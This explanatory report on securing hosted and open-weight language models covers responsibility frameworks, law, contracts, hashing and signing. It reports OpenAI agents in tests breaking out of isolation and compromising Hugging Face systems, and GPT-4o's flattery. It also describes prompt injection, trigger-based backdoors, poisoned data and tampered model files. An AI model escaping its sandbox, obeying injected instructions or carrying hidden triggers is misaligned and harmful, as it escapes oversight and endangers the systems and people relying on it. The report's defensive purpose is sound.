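# Securing hosted and open-weight language models that an organisation cannot inspect

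## What can a team see of a model it did not build?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use these models to answer customers and write software, but most of these companies did not train the model they use. Some send requests to a model hosted on another organisation's machines, while others download the model's files and run it themselves. In both cases, nobody can tell how the model will behave just by examining its parts. Ordinary security questions, such as where the software came from and whether anyone has changed it, are also harder to answer, to a degree that depends on how much of the model the organisation can see.

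### From input to output

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and starts the calculation again for the next. One setting, the temperature T, governs the conversion:

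probability of token v = exp(s_v / T) ÷ (sum of exp(s_u / T) over all tokens u)

Here s_v is the score of token v. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token is chosen 73 percent of the time at T = 1, 88 percent of the time at T = 0.5, and almost always when T is close to zero. The same model therefore writes more or less predictable text depending on T, which is not part of the model.

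A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine its outputs. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. Models that anyone can download range from under 1 billion weights to nearly 3 trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

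Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task, and can change every weight. Another method uses fewer resources: it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the serving software loads along with the model. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, stores two thin tables of numbers for each large table it modifies, and the software adds their product to the large table. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 (the width of the thin tables) needs 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original 16.8 million, but can still change what the model writes.

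### Three arrangements

With a closed model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights private and sells access. The organisation using the model sends a prompt through an API (a fixed format in which programs exchange requests) and gets text back.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Many customers never handle the weights themselves, because they buy access from a third party that runs the model on its own machines. Anyone who runs a model as a service is its host, and a popular model may have a dozen or more hosts. OpenRouter, for instance, passes requests to dozens of providers through a single interface.

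The organisation using the model can also download the weights, usually from Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than 3 million models, and run them itself. Open-weight models of both sorts have quickly become common. Gillin reports that their share of token traffic through Vercel's AI Gateway, an intermediary, rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. That figure excludes customers who call a developer directly, so it probably overstates the share of the whole market.

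| Who can see… | Closed model on its developer's machines | Open-weight model on a third party's machines | Open-weight model on the organisation's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Anyone can see the published file; only the host sees the copy that runs | Anyone can see the published file; the using organisation sees the copy that runs |
| Training data | Developer | Developer, unless it publishes the data | Developer, unless it publishes the data; the using organisation sees any fine-tuning data of its own |
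| Serving software | Developer | Host | Using organisation |
| Prompts | Using organisation and developer | Using organisation and host | Using organisation |
| Outputs | Using organisation and developer | Using organisation and host | Using organisation |
| Logs | Developer sees the server's logs; using organisation sees only what it records itself | Host sees the server's logs; using organisation sees only what it records itself | Using organisation, if it switches logging on |

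Customers of hosted services typically get a fixed interface and cannot control how the host samples tokens or what it logs, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out. If a model reasons before it answers, the customer may see only a summary of that reasoning. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies relays, which resell access to models. Their customers cannot directly verify that the model they asked for produced the reply.

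The middle column is the least intuitive, because the weights are public but nobody outside the host can see which copy it has loaded or what it does to the text on the way in and out. In *API-TAIL*, TokenRhythm Technologies (2026) used hosts' documentation and a short probe to sort the endpoints (the network addresses where hosts offer a model) for two open-weight models. Twenty-six looked unaltered. Ten others ran weights cut down to about four bits each, placed their own system prompt (standing instructions) before the customer's text, or ignored the customer's temperature setting. This need not be cheating, but it means that two customers who order the same model by name can get different things. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguished such pairs of endpoints by their text alone, perfectly for one Qwen model but only weakly for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.67 on a scale where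 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The endpoints in each pair differed in both host and weight precision, so either could be the cause.

Running the model in-house removes most of these blind spots. Cooley (2026) notes in *Unlocking the Weights* that hosted services require a customer to send prompts and data to a third party, whereas an open-weight model can run entirely inside the company's own systems. But the team usually still cannot see the original training data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lazare, veni foras* that users commonly download a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version that someone else has uploaded, rather than the developer's release.

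The arrangements also differ in how they change. A file on the organisation's own disk stays the same until someone replaces it, while a hosted model can change from one day to the next. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to its hosted model GPT-4o but cannot recall copies of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Customers of a hosted model therefore receive both repairs and faults without doing anything themselves.

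### Having the weights and understanding them

A reviewer can find and read a rule in source code, such as an instruction to refuse anyone who is not an administrator, but a file of weights has no such lines. If a model follows such a rule, the rule is spread over many numbers, most of which are also used in other calculations. At the end of 2025, the front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a research series on the internals of language models, still stated that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

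Researchers have begun to dispute how hard it is to understand a model's internals. Part of a model's calculation is done by neurons, small units that each compute one number from the text so far and add a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the model's running state. For years the common view was that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates instead that about 90 percent of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts their positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata adds that the exact figure depends on the thresholds chosen.

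Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing prediction in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view of single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

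Some researchers doubt that this helps much. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings is understood, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting in MIT Technology Review. Another objection is based on measurements in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

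Both camps may well be right, since they measure different things. Most neurons may have a short, accurate description. But a security team needs to know what thousands of neurons will do together on an input nobody has tried, and no one can yet work that out from the descriptions.

White-box access means access to a model's weights and internal calculations as well as its replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that this access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks on the model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. A tester who can only send prompts and read replies has black-box access, which gives sound but limited evidence about the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum any audit needs, and notes that even white-box access typically leaves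 out the training data.

A team that holds a model's weights can freeze a version, repeat a test under identical settings and read exact probabilities where a hosted service returns only text. The weights also allow newer checks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained in. This method requires a copy of the original model. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that does not need one, but it looks for only one kind of tampering. It flagged 91.4 percent of the files they had tampered with and 9.7 percent of those they had not.

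### What can go wrong

Five kinds of trouble recur with models that an organisation did not build.

- An altered file: someone changes a model before the organisation loads it, adding either malicious code or a harmful behaviour in the weights themselves, two threats that Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) keeps apart because malware scanners address only the code.
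- Poisoned data: someone places examples in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, which can go as far as running an attacker's commands on the victim's machine, as Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn.
- Stolen access: someone obtains a credential, meaning a secret such as an API key that proves a caller's identity, and uses the model or the systems behind it in the owner's name.
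- A changed or substituted hosted model: the host updates the model, compresses it or swaps in a cheaper one under the same name, and an audit cited by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, found 11 of 31 commercial endpoints whose output did not match the model they advertised.
- A model that misbehaves without any attacker: training or an update produces harmful behaviour that nobody intended, such as the excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm that outside evaluators found in GPT-4o after its April 2025 update.

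These problems overlap. To a customer, the GPT-4o update was both a changed hosted model and a misbehaving one. The risks are greater when the model is an agent, meaning that it is connected to tools that let it act. Software extracts a command from the model's text, runs it and feeds the result back as new input, so bad output can lead to a harmful action. Zeng and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during internal security tests with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems without direction from an outside attacker.

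Another attack, prompt injection, leaves the model unchanged. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of doing what its user wanted. This works because the system prompt, the user's request and the fetched material all reach the model as one run of tokens, and nothing reliably separates instructions from information. Zeng and colleagues contrast prompt injection with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An injected instruction has to appear in the input, where a filter might catch it, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be a harmless string, such as the name of a repository, because the harmful part is already in the weights.

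### The example company

The worked example throughout is an invented company of 500 people that uses two models. One is a hosted model that drafts replies for customer support, and the company's software calls it 200,000 times a day. The other is an open-weight model that the company downloaded and fine-tuned on its own code. It runs on the company's own machines as a programming agent that reads repositories, runs tests and edits files.

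For customer support, the company sees the prompts it sends, the replies it gets and whatever it records of the two. It would see no more if a third party hosted the model instead of the developer. Its staff cannot read every exchange. Calls average 2.3 a second around the clock, so reading them at one a minute over an eight-hour day would occupy more than 400 of the 500 employees. If the host swapped the model without notice, the company's only evidence would be a change in the replies.

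For the programming agent, the company has nearly everything, including the weights, the fine-tuning data, the serving software and the logs, but it lacks the original model's training data. Because the company hosts the model and developed the fine-tuned version, it takes on security duties that a provider would otherwise have. Nobody else has published a copy of the fine-tuned version that the company could check its own against.

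An altered file or poisoned data could reach the company directly through the agent, while a silent substitution mainly threatens customer support. Prompt injection threatens both systems. A customer can hide an instruction in a support request, and the likely damage is a reply that the company would never have approved. If the agent opens an outside library while repairing a failing test, an instruction hidden in a comment there can lead it to run a command with all the agent's permissions.

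## Which security duties fall on the organisation that uses the model?

A company that keeps its servers in its own building is responsible for all of their security, from the lock on the door to the passwords. If it rents servers from a cloud provider, the provider takes over part of that work. Cloud companies call this split "shared responsibility" and publish charts showing which jobs remain with the customer.

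How much the provider takes over depends on the service. A customer that rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service) installs and patches its own operating systems. If it rents a platform, the provider maintains the operating systems and the customer supplies only its application. If it rents finished software, such as email, the provider runs the application too. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* lists what the customer is always responsible for: its data, its endpoints (the devices its staff use), its accounts and its access management. An attacker who has an employee's password can get into that employee's email even if the email service has no security flaws.

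The same page briefly extends the idea to AI services. Microsoft secures the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and the platform's own safeguards. The customer is responsible for how it uses AI, including protecting sensitive data, managing prompts, mitigating prompt injection and complying with the law.

Security duties are harder to divide for a model than for an operating system. Suppose the example company's support model follows an instruction hidden in a complaint and drafts a reply containing another customer's address. The developer trained a model that cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information, the host ran it without a filter that caught the attack, and the company gave the model access to the customer database. Any of the three could have made the leak less likely, and each can plausibly blame the others.

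### Three ways to divide the work

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project whose contributors include Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM. In mid-2026 it announced an AI Shared Responsibility Framework, which is meant to settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. The framework has five layers: the business use of AI, the information involved, the application, the platform that serves the model, and the model provider. It assigns each component in those layers to exactly one responsible party.

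CoSAI works through a leak much like the one above. It holds the model provider responsible for the base model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting the model's known weaknesses, and the platform provider responsible for protections in the infrastructure. The application developer has to supply the filters, input checks and limits on data access that should have stopped the leak. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for the rules on which data the chatbot could reach.

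Microsoft's shorter version makes the customer responsible for prompt injection, while CoSAI makes the model provider share that responsibility. Nobody yet knows how to remove the weakness, so in practice the provider can offer documentation and gradual improvement. That still helps a customer decide whether to connect a model to a database. In a dispute, a customer whose filter failed can also ask whether the provider had disclosed the attack that got through.

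The layer for business use covers failures that can happen without an attacker. CoSAI cites Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable in 2024 after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. CoSAI also describes how customers got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. In CoSAI's view, nobody at either business was clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise. The example company's support model could make the same kind of mistake about a refund, so somebody there has to set limits on what it can promise and check that it stays within them.

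The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) approach the matter as a checklist. Their AI customer is any organisation that consumes AI services, platforms or applications, and it must design and enforce controls against security, privacy and compliance risks within its own walls. An auditor who follows the guidelines looks for evidence such as:

- an independent assessment at least once a year, which the people who manage the AI systems do not control;
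- records of prompt injection tests;
- API keys in a secrets manager instead of in the code;
- a procedure for reviewing a vendor's new model version and for rolling back;
- a written acceptance of the risk whenever the organisation postpones a repair.

The Cloud Security Alliance also has the auditor confirm that the customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits. This is the main difference from CoSAI, which wants one owner for each component. The two approaches are compatible if one party does a job and another checks it, but the Cloud Security Alliance asks much more of the customer. A hosted model's customer cannot inspect the machines, so its checking will often consist of reading the provider's assurance documents.

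All three schemes work best when the organisation can contact the model's provider. Microsoft describes services that it sells itself. CoSAI makes the model provider responsible for documenting where training data came from and for handling vulnerability reports, and the Cloud Security Alliance has customers request assurance documents from model providers. But an organisation that downloads a modified model from a stranger's Hugging Face account may have no contract and nobody to answer its questions. In that case, it has to carry out the provider's duties itself or accept the risk.

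As an agent gains autonomy, CoSAI also moves responsibility from its users towards the application developer and the provider of the agent platform. In its example, a financial firm lets an agent negotiate supplier contracts. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for the limits on what it can agree to, and the firm for the business rules and for deciding when a human must step in. The example company built its programming agent and runs it on its own machines, so it holds all three roles. It can still relieve its individual programmers of responsibility for what the agent does unattended.

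### The duties in each arrangement

The matrix below combines the three schemes and applies them to the arrangements a using organisation can choose from.

| Duty | Closed model on its developer's machines | Open-weight model on a third party's machines | Open-weight model on the organisation's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on permitted uses | Using organisation | Using organisation | Using organisation |
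| Protect data in prompts | Using organisation until it sends them; then developer | Using organisation until it sends them; then host | Using organisation |
| Manage credentials and permissions | Using organisation | Using organisation | Using organisation |
| Document the model's weaknesses | Developer | Developer | Developer; using organisation for its own fine-tuned version |
| Establish which model is running | Developer names it; using organisation can test only the replies | Host names it; using organisation can test only the replies | Using organisation checks the file |
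| Secure the machines and serving software | Developer | Host | Using organisation |
| Filter harmful inputs and outputs | Developer; using organisation adds filters for its own purposes | Host, if the contract includes it; otherwise using organisation | Using organisation |
| Test the model for the intended task | Using organisation | Using organisation | Using organisation |
| Check fine-tuning data | Using organisation, if it fine-tunes | Using organisation, if it fine-tunes | Using organisation, if it fine-tunes |
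| Keep logs | Developer on the server; using organisation at its own end | Host on the server; using organisation at its own end | Using organisation |
| Update and retest | Developer updates; using organisation retests | Host updates; using organisation retests | Using organisation |
| Respond to an incident | Developer repairs the service; using organisation protects its own systems and customers | Host repairs the service; using organisation protects its own systems and customers | Using organisation |
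| Keep a fallback | Using organisation | Using organisation | Using organisation |

The middle column needs the most care because the developer may have no contract with the customer, and the host may be unable to repair a model it did not train. Using a reputable host does not remove the problem. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft examines prominent models in its catalogue, and that it evaluated DeepSeek R1 for safety and had its own testers attack it. But Microsoft warns that no scan detects every malicious action, and it tells customers to decide for themselves whether to trust a model's provider, as they would with any software library.

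The left-hand column applies to the example company's support model, for which the company shares about half the work. The right-hand column applies to its programming agent, where "using organisation" could mean several teams. One team fine-tuned the model, another runs the servers and a third issues credentials. If the agent leaks a password, each team may assume that another was monitoring it, so the company needs to name who is responsible for each row.

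### What Microsoft and NVIDIA tell users of open weights

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on that right-hand column, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. It sorts the risks into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance distinguishes 30 types of risk within these categories.

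The guidance does not treat open weights as inherently dangerous. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft, who announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026), holds that open and closed models share many underlying risks and that how a model is deployed determines how those risks materialise. A closed model frequently comes with filters and security monitoring supplied by the provider, while an open-weight model often comes as a file with neither. Anyone who has the file can change or remove the model's safety behaviour, including anyone who handled it before the organisation received it.

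An organisation can also weaken a model by accident. According to Microsoft and NVIDIA, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. This risk applies to the example company, which fine-tuned its programming agent and would naturally judge the result by testing whether the code works. An agent that had become more willing to run a destructive command could still pass those tests.

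The guidance recommends confirming a file's origin, preferably with a cryptographic signature, before testing its behaviour, and recording an unsigned file as an open risk. The deploying organisation also takes on the ordinary work of running a service. Cooley lists access controls, infrastructure maintenance, usage monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and vulnerability management among its responsibilities.

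Further training can build some of the missing protection into the model. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an analyst who uses an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection. No provider filters the analyst's requests, so the model has to recognise dangerous ones. Scale trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning further and tested it on 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resembled them. When the model reasoned before answering, the training lowered its risk score from 25.8 to 15.3 (lower is better), but its score for refusing harmless requests rose from 8.0 to 12.5 percent.

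In a separate experiment, Scale trained a larger Nemotron model not to profile people, for instance by guessing which job candidates were foreign-born. Training raised the share of such requests the model declined from 8 to 59 percent, though it still complied with about four in ten. It completed 99.8 percent of the lawful versions of the same tasks. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. Scale sells this kind of work and built the profiling test itself. Even so, the low cost suggests that most of the work is now building the tests and collecting good examples, which is a problem for a company without specialists. In December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing such risks and possible mitigations, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026).

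### Whether open weights lighten the load

Open weights were already politically contested when the guidance appeared. On 24 July 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter entitled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which asked the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. ComplexDiscovery reported that 25 companies and organisations had signed it, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026) reports Huang's argument that open models strengthen security.

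For an organisation that uses a model, the best argument for open weights is that access to them gives testers more evidence, which NVIDIA stresses on a page about auditing models. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute says that open weights also let many more people attack the models to find faults, but that they bring their own risks.

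A provider's safeguards can also block legitimate security work. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* describes a team investigating a cyberattack that had about 17,000 events to analyse. The first models it tried refused because the material contained exploit code and attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Running it locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the team's own systems.

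An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself loses the provider's safeguards and the staff who maintain them. Access to the weights lets it do security work that a provider might otherwise do, but many organisations will not do that work. A bank with its own machine learning team may be better off overall, but a 500-person company whose engineers have never tested a model for hidden behaviour probably will not be, unless it pays someone to do the testing.

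Anthropic, which sells closed models, does not oppose open weights, although people sometimes think it does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) lists what Amodei wants instead: controls on exports of powerful chips, measures against large-scale copying of one model's abilities into another, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. Such tests would give a customer some information about the model as the developer released it, but would not cover a copy that someone had since modified.

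NVIDIA and Anthropic both have clear commercial interests in this dispute, since NVIDIA sells the chips that organisations need to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The dispute is mainly about what governments should permit, and there is less disagreement about who must secure a deployed model. In *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls*, Tarre (2026) covers an alliance that NVIDIA launched to promote open approaches to AI security, and reports that many specialists see the main weaknesses in how organisations deploy and control AI systems.

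### What the law requires of users

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on deployers, its term for organisations that use AI systems. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens applicants for jobs or credit. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

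The retention duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, which with a hosted model may mean only the deployer's own records. Data protection law, however, forbids the deployer from keeping personal data for longer than it needs. The deployer therefore has to set a retention period for each kind of log and be able to justify it.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these rules would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, so a company should confirm which date is in force before making plans.

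Drafting support replies and editing code are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But if the example company's personnel department asked the support model to rank applicants, or its managers used the programming agent to evaluate programmers, the system would probably count as high-risk.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the much heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department could therefore make its company a provider by using a system for a new, high-risk purpose, even if nobody modifies the model's weights.

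Fine-tuning raises a different question, because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that contain them. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission treats an organisation that modifies such a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A common estimate of the computation in training is

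C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. Fine-tuning a model leaves N unchanged, so the comparison comes down to tokens. Suppose the programming agent has 30 billion weights, that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and that the company fine-tuned it on 1 billion tokens of code. The fine-tuning used one fifteen-thousandth of the original computation, far below a third.

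A company often does not know how much computation the developer used. In that case, the guidelines use a fixed figure for ordinary general-purpose models, a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The company's fine-tuning took 6 × 30 billion × 1 billion = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about 0.5 percent of that figure. Few organisations that use a model will become model providers in this way, and one that did would have to provide documentation only for its own modification.

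The Act also affects how much a user can learn about a model. Cooley explains that the Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties to write technical documentation and pass information downstream. A security team may therefore have less documentation to review. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption because their licences restrict their use.

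The US state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027), place their main duties on large companies that train the most capable models. A company that only uses such a model has no duties under these laws, but it can read the safety frameworks that developers must publish.

Industry-specific rules may apply to the user sooner. In one of CoSAI's examples, a hospital that deploys a diagnostic tool has to show US Food and Drug Administration auditors who validated the tool's outputs and what happened when the underlying model changed. A bank that uses AI in credit decisions needs to show its examiners that someone with authority reviewed the model for bias.

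The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers more practical help. It maintains a large catalogue of security controls and publishes overlays, which select and adapt controls for a particular setting. In August 2025 it proposed separate AI overlays for organisations that use a generative model, use or fine-tune a predictive one, run a single agent, run several agents together, or develop AI. Private companies don't have to follow NIST's catalogue unless a contract or regulator requires it, but dividing the overlays by use makes the relevant ones easier to find. The example company would read the overlay on generative models for customer support and the one on single agents for its programming agent.

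### What contracts cover

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's losses from a third party's claim. Many hosted services offer one to customers whose model output infringes a copyright. Cooley warns that an organisation that runs an open-weight model itself may have no such protection, either for infringement or for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. A company that hosts open-weight models for others may offer contractual protection, which is one reason to pay for the option in the middle column of the matrix. An indemnity covers only the losses listed in it, and a customer who is falsely promised a refund will still bring the claim against the company that made the promise.

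Open-weight licences mostly impose conditions on the user. Some limit commercial use or volume, and some forbid using the model's output to train a competitor. A few require the user to publish derived models on the same terms, which would be awkward for a company that had fine-tuned a model on its private code. The licence on a fine-tuning dataset can create the same problem.

Data retention needs its own clause in the contract. The host receives every prompt, so the customer has to know how long the host keeps prompts, where it stores them, who can read them and whether it trains on them. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that the customer regularly verifies where its AI data is stored and whether that location complies with local law. A promise to delete prompts immediately protects privacy, but the host will then have nothing to hand over after an incident, and the customer's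 own logs will be the only record.

A clause on notice of changes should state how far in advance the host will announce a new model version and whether the customer can stay on the old one for a time. It should also state whether "change" includes compression, new filters and a new system prompt, since hosts may regard those as routine maintenance. The example company could ask for 30 days' notice, which is enough to run its tests on the new version and adjust its prompts.

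Notice of incidents is more urgent because the customer may have its own deadlines for reporting them. EU data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. A host that processes the data on the organisation's behalf must report a breach to the organisation without undue delay. The contract can set a deadline in hours for that report and name the person to contact. It can also require notice of events that may not count as a personal data breach, such as the theft of an API key or the discovery of a serious weakness in the model. An organisation that has downloaded a model's weights receives no such notices, so it has to follow the developer's announcements and the security press.

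### When a model becomes unavailable

Service contracts rarely promise that a model will stay available indefinitely. Developers retire old versions, hosts fail and governments change the rules. The market for hosted models is also concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Reflection, reports that three providers account for about 88 percent of US businesses' API use in production. An outage at one of them could therefore send many customers looking for spare capacity at the same time.

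A downloaded model keeps running if its developer disappears, but using it can still become illegal. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the US Department of Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List. Listing them would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that release open-weight models. Cooley advises companies to plan for changes in licence terms, availability and regulation before they deploy a model.

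The example company handles too many customer support requests to fall back on people, so it needs a second model from a different developer and host, with a signed contract, working credentials and prompts that its staff have already tested. Sending 1 percent of the traffic to this backup, or 2,000 calls a day, would show whether it still works. The company could more easily do without its programming agent for a week, because programmers can write code themselves. But if it lost the right to use the agent's underlying model, it would have to start again from another one, using fine-tuning data and tests that it had kept separately from the weights.

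## How can a team establish which model it is running?

A model's name is weak evidence of which model it is. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model so that it gave a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the developer's name with one letter missing. Anyone who overlooked the missing letter got the altered model, which worked normally on almost every other subject. A hosted model's name is even weaker evidence, because the host chooses which model runs under it.

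Microsoft and NVIDIA advise establishing where a model file came from before testing how it behaves. This order makes sense because a test result applies only to the copy tested. A team can establish exactly which copy of a model it has downloaded, but it usually has to infer which hosted model it is using from the model's replies.

### Hashes and signatures

A team can check its copy of a model by computing the file's cryptographic hash and comparing it with the hash the developer published. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one weight out of 30 billion changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.

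This comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. An attacker who takes over a developer's account on a download site can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the file with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls only the download page cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

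A model usually consists of many files, and signing each one separately would be clumsy and would not reveal a missing file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing the files as a set. The signing software hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. If someone swaps a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they also change the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

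People lose long-lived private keys or leave them on shared machines. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets a developer sign a model by logging in to an existing account instead. It issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. To verify the model, the recipient specifies the account that should have signed it and the service that authenticates that account, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows in its sample commands.

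Naming the account that should have signed the model is the most important step. Mithril could have validly signed its altered model with its own account, and a check that accepts any valid signature would have passed it. Google (2023) argues that signatures make this kind of attack detectable, because a tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to whoever tampered with it. But this helps only a team that recorded beforehand whose signature it expected.

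OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names two large download sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, that have built in the signing standard. Many models still come without a signature. A team can hash an unsigned model's files on arrival and compare the hashes of every later copy with those of the first. This catches tampering that happens after the first download, but not before it.

### Pinning a revision and keeping an inventory

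The owner of a Hugging Face repository can upload new weights or edit a configuration file at any time, and software that requests the model by name alone gets the newest version. The repository keeps a history of versions, each with a unique 40-character identifier. A team that puts this identifier in its download script gets the same files every time, or an error if they are no longer available. The team also needs its own copy, because the owner can delete the repository.

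An inventory, or bill of materials, should record each model's source repository and revision, the hash of every file, the signer, the licence, the model it derives from and the systems that use it. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software inventories, have fields for models. If the team learns that someone has hijacked an uploader's account, it can search the inventory for that uploader's models instead of checking every server.

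Most of these entries are only as reliable as the person who typed them. Maruseac and colleagues want the signature to cover more of them, including the training data sources, the model version and the hardware used. They are working on this with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also aims for tamper-proof records about models.

### File formats and the files around the weights

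Opening some model files can run malicious code on the machine. Pickle, a long-standing Python format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can import and call any function on the machine, so a malicious pickle file can run a command as soon as someone loads it, before the model produces any output. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most common software for training models, by default restrict what a pickle file can call, but older programs and custom settings may not.

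A safetensors file contains a header that lists the tables of weights and their sizes, followed by the weights themselves. It contains no code for the loading software to run. But the file's repository may also contain Python files, which some loading software will run if the user turns on an option to allow this. To keep the protection of safetensors, a team has to leave that option off or review the code first.

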